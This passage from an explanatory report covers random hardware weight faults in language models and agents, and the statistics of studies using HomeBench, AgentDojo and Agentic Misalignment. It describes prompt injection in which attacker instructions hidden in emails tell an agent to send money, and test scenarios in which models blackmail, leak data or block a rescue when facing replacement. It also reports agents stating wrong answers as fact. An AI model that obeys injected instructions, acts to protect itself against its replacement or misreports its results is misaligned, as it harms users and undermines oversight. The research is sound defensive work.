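   3   4   ×  2   1  =   59*  4

column sums of A:              4   6
the same, multiplied by W:    80   6
column sums of Y:             80   6

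* wrong value
```

The correct first column of Y would add up to 16, but both calculations use the wrong weight, so their results match. To detect such a fault, the program would need checksums of the weights computed before the flip.

Another check is to generate the first token twice and start again if the two tokens differ. This detected 82.20% of the harmful activation faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.37%. But it can also miss faults in prefill, because they can corrupt the cache, and both attempts then read the same wrong values. The test injected faults both in prefill and in the short first-token stage. Most real faults would occur in prefill, so the detection rate in normal use would probably be lower.

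Another remedy is to run the down-projection in INT8. On ARC, this raised Phi's accuracy from 81.76% to 83.01% when a fault occurred, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when none did. INT8 therefore improves average accuracy only if faults occur in at least 39% of answers on ARC, or 31% on BoolQ. Random hardware faults are far rarer, so the method would make sense only if better quantization removed the loss of accuracy in fault-free runs.

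The researchers also tried adding solved examples to the prompt. With ten examples instead of none, Phi's accuracy on ARC under faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its fault-free accuracy stayed about the same. But longer prompts take more computation, and too many examples can make answers worse.

*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a separate check for wrong weights. When engineers deploy the model, they run a fixed test input through it and store the output of the last block. The program later repeats the test, and a different output means that a weight has changed. In the best configuration, this detected up to 99% of single flips. The check can't protect answers that the model gives between a flip and the next test, so with longer intervals between tests, more users might receive a wrong answer.

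## Random weight faults in language model agents

An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a *tool call*, which is a command in a fixed format, for example to search a calendar or make a bank transfer. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next step. A fault can therefore make the agent switch on the wrong device or pay the wrong person, as well as corrupt an answer.

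*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson et al., 2026) is the main study of random weight faults in agents. It compared more than 2,400 fault-free runs with more than 4,300 faulty ones (6,814 in total), using Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B. In each faulty run, two random bits in one random weight stayed flipped throughout. The results, like the earlier ones for double flips, apply mainly to memory without ECC.

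### Three tests for agents

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model controls a simulated smart home. It has more than 170,000 instructions for 100 homes, each with at least 47 devices. The model receives the state of every device and has to name the right room, device and command. Some instructions ask for a device or function that doesn't exist, and the model should reject these. An instruction counts as a success only if every operation in it is right. Even without faults, the best of the 13 models tested succeeded on only 74.4% of instructions.

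*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent. It gives agents 97 tasks involving email, messaging, travel bookings and banking. In an attack called *prompt injection*, some of the emails, web pages or files the agent reads contain an attacker's instruction, such as to send the attacker money. The test measures *utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes, and *attack success*, the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wants. A program checks both from the final state of the simulated accounts.

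For the third test, Rubey and colleagues ran the Inspect Evals version of *Agentic Misalignment*, which puts the model in a fictional company. The model reads emails that give it an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak confidential information or prevent a rescue from a fire. In some variants, the company also plans to replace or restrict the model. A second language model judges whether the model's response is harmful.

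### How a loop can repair an error or make it worse

Suppose a user asks for the bedroom to be heated to 21 degrees. This invented example shows two mistakes that a wrong weight might cause:

```
                     malformed call           valid but wrong call

 model writes        set_heat(bedroom, 21     set_heat(kitchen, 21)
 program returns     error: missing ")"       done
 likely next step    model tries again        model reports success
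```

The malformed call does no harm by itself, because the program can't execute it. The error message changes the model's input, so the faulty weight acts on different activations and the second attempt may be correct.

The call is valid but heats the wrong room, and the program reports success. If the agent later has to check the temperature or calculate the heating costs, it starts from a false record of what it did.

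Some faults damage the model so badly that it keeps writing the same token. It then never completes a tool call, so the program has no error to report. Each repeated token also becomes part of the input for the next one, which makes the model less likely to stop repeating itself.

### How often agents recovered

Rubey and colleagues found that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, but from none of the runs with endlessly repeated tokens.

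The recovery rates are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the same models write malformed calls without a fault. It reports a malformed-call rate of 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B under faults, but is inconsistent about whether this is a share of runs or of all tool calls. Models without injected faults can also write malformed calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that most of GPT-4o-mini's calls failed validation in a test that didn't show models the names of the required arguments.

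The faults probably did not cause most of the malformed calls. Only one double flip in eight includes the top exponent bit, and most of the others do little damage. Qwen3.8-27B also completed more AgentDojo tasks with faults than without. If many of its malformed calls were ordinary mistakes, the recovery rate partly measures how well the model corrects such mistakes.

Agents seem to recover more often from tool faults than from weight faults. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four agents and found that 19% to 68% of the runs still ended correctly. A failed tool may work on the next attempt, whereas a wrong weight affects every attempt. But the two studies measure recovery differently, so the size of the gap means little.

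### Lower accuracy and longer output

On HomeBench, faults reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4%. Rubey and colleagues don't say how many runs each percentage is based on. With 1,000 independent runs in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.9 points, slightly less than the 4.2-point drop. This drop is more credible than the study's other differences because the study has enough runs in total for groups of that size, and runs stuck on one token are an obvious cause of failure.

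The faults also increased the number of output tokens by 38.0% overall, but 96% of the additional tokens came from the runs with repeated tokens, none of which recovered. The other runs account for an increase of only about 1.5%. Rubey and colleagues conclude that recovery increases costs, but it can have added no more than this 1.5% to the output.

The 38.0% also depends on the test settings, because a model stuck repeating one token runs until it reaches the program's length limit. Doubling the limit would roughly double the waste. A program that stops the model after, for example, 100 identical tokens would avoid most of this waste and could restart the task on another machine.

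### Valid calls with the wrong content

A few faults led to errors that were harder to notice. The agent behaved normally and wrote fluent text, but one of its actions did not match the user's request, as in the kitchen example. A format check tests whether the tool exists and whether each argument has the right type. "Kitchen" is a real room and 21 is a permitted temperature, so the call passes. To find the mistake, the program would have to compare the call with the request.

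Gurram measured how often such a call leads to a wrong final answer. In simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks, he replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When other language models graded the same answers against a short description of the task, the measured increase was only 2.5 points, because they could not distinguish a plausible temperature for the wrong city from one for the right city.

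Agents are more likely to miss an error that comes without a warning. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six healthy models. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how many errors they noticed, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Asking the agents to check every result made no difference.

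In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and the share reached 38% when a tool returned incomplete data. In both studies the tools were faulty and the models were undamaged. An agent with a wrong weight may be worse at noticing errors, since it checks its work with the same damaged model. A test for changed weights, such as LM-Fix, has the advantage of not depending on whether the output looks plausible.

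### Harmful actions and prompt injection

Faults changed behaviour in both directions. The table shows utility on AgentDojo and the share of harmful responses in Agentic Misalignment.

| Model | Utility without faults | Utility with faults | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.0% | 52.3% | rose from 33.3% to 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0% | 57.0% | fell slightly |
| Granite4.1-30B | 32.0% | 28.4% | fell slightly |

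Average attack success on AgentDojo hardly changed.

The rise in harmful responses is probably based on very few runs. The fault-free rates in this test are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests 18 runs per model, and the rates with faults are consistent with about 90 runs. The increase would then be from 6 of 18 to 38 of 90. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 15-point fall to a 33-point rise. With two more harmful responses among the 18 fault-free runs, the fault-free rate would have been 44.4%, higher than the rate with faults.

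The interval could be too wide, because the 18 runs may be 18 versions of the scenario. If a fault-free model responds to each version the same way every time, even a small difference could be real. Repeating the fault-free runs would show whether it does. Published results for the test suggest that small samples are unreliable. Inspect Evals reports a harmfulness score of 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ten runs, compared with 65% in the original report, though differences between the two versions of the test may also have contributed. If runs are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 33.3% to 42.2% would require about 460 runs in each group.

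The utility scores also vary by chance. A random hardware fault is unlikely to make Qwen3.8-27B better at office tasks, so its gain of 6.0 points roughly indicates how much the scores can move without any real effect. The other two models lost less than that, 3.7 and 3.6 points, so their losses could also be due to chance. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* supports this, as it gives standard errors of 3.8 and 4.8 points for the utility of two other models without attacks.

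Agents vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 tasks. When they repeated the set ten times with the same agent, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics in this kind of research.

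Weight faults can reduce harmful responses without making a model safer, because a model that only repeats one token can't write a blackmail email. If a tenth of the faults had this effect and the others had none, a harmful response rate of 33.3% would fall to 30.0%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models were often harder to attack with prompt injection because they failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. Damaged runs could hide an increase in attack success among the runs that still work. Reporting attack success separately for runs with coherent output would reveal such an increase.

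### One fault that made attacks more successful

Rubey and colleagues also replayed a single fault across AgentDojo. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% while utility stayed intact, so an operator who monitored only task completion would not have noticed the fault.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Both percentages are whole numbers, so each may come from 100 cases. If so, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points, slightly more than the increase. If both rates come from the same 100 cases, a paired comparison could be more sensitive. The increase would then be statistically significant if the outcome changed in no more than about 30 cases, counting both directions, but the study doesn't report how many changed.

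The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, but the replay is still useful because most of its cases were new. If the increase is real, two flipped bits in one weight can weaken an agent's resistance to attack without affecting its ordinary work. Replaying a single fault can't establish how many others have this effect.

The small change in average attack success doesn't rule out such faults either. If one fault in 20 raised attack success by 12 points and the rest did nothing, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, far too little to detect here. To estimate how common these faults are, researchers would have to draw faults at random, replay each one on the same set of cases, and compare the results with several fault-free runs. A single fault-free run isn't enough. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on average but only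 15.5% in all five attempts, so a task that succeeds without a fault and fails with one may have failed by chance.
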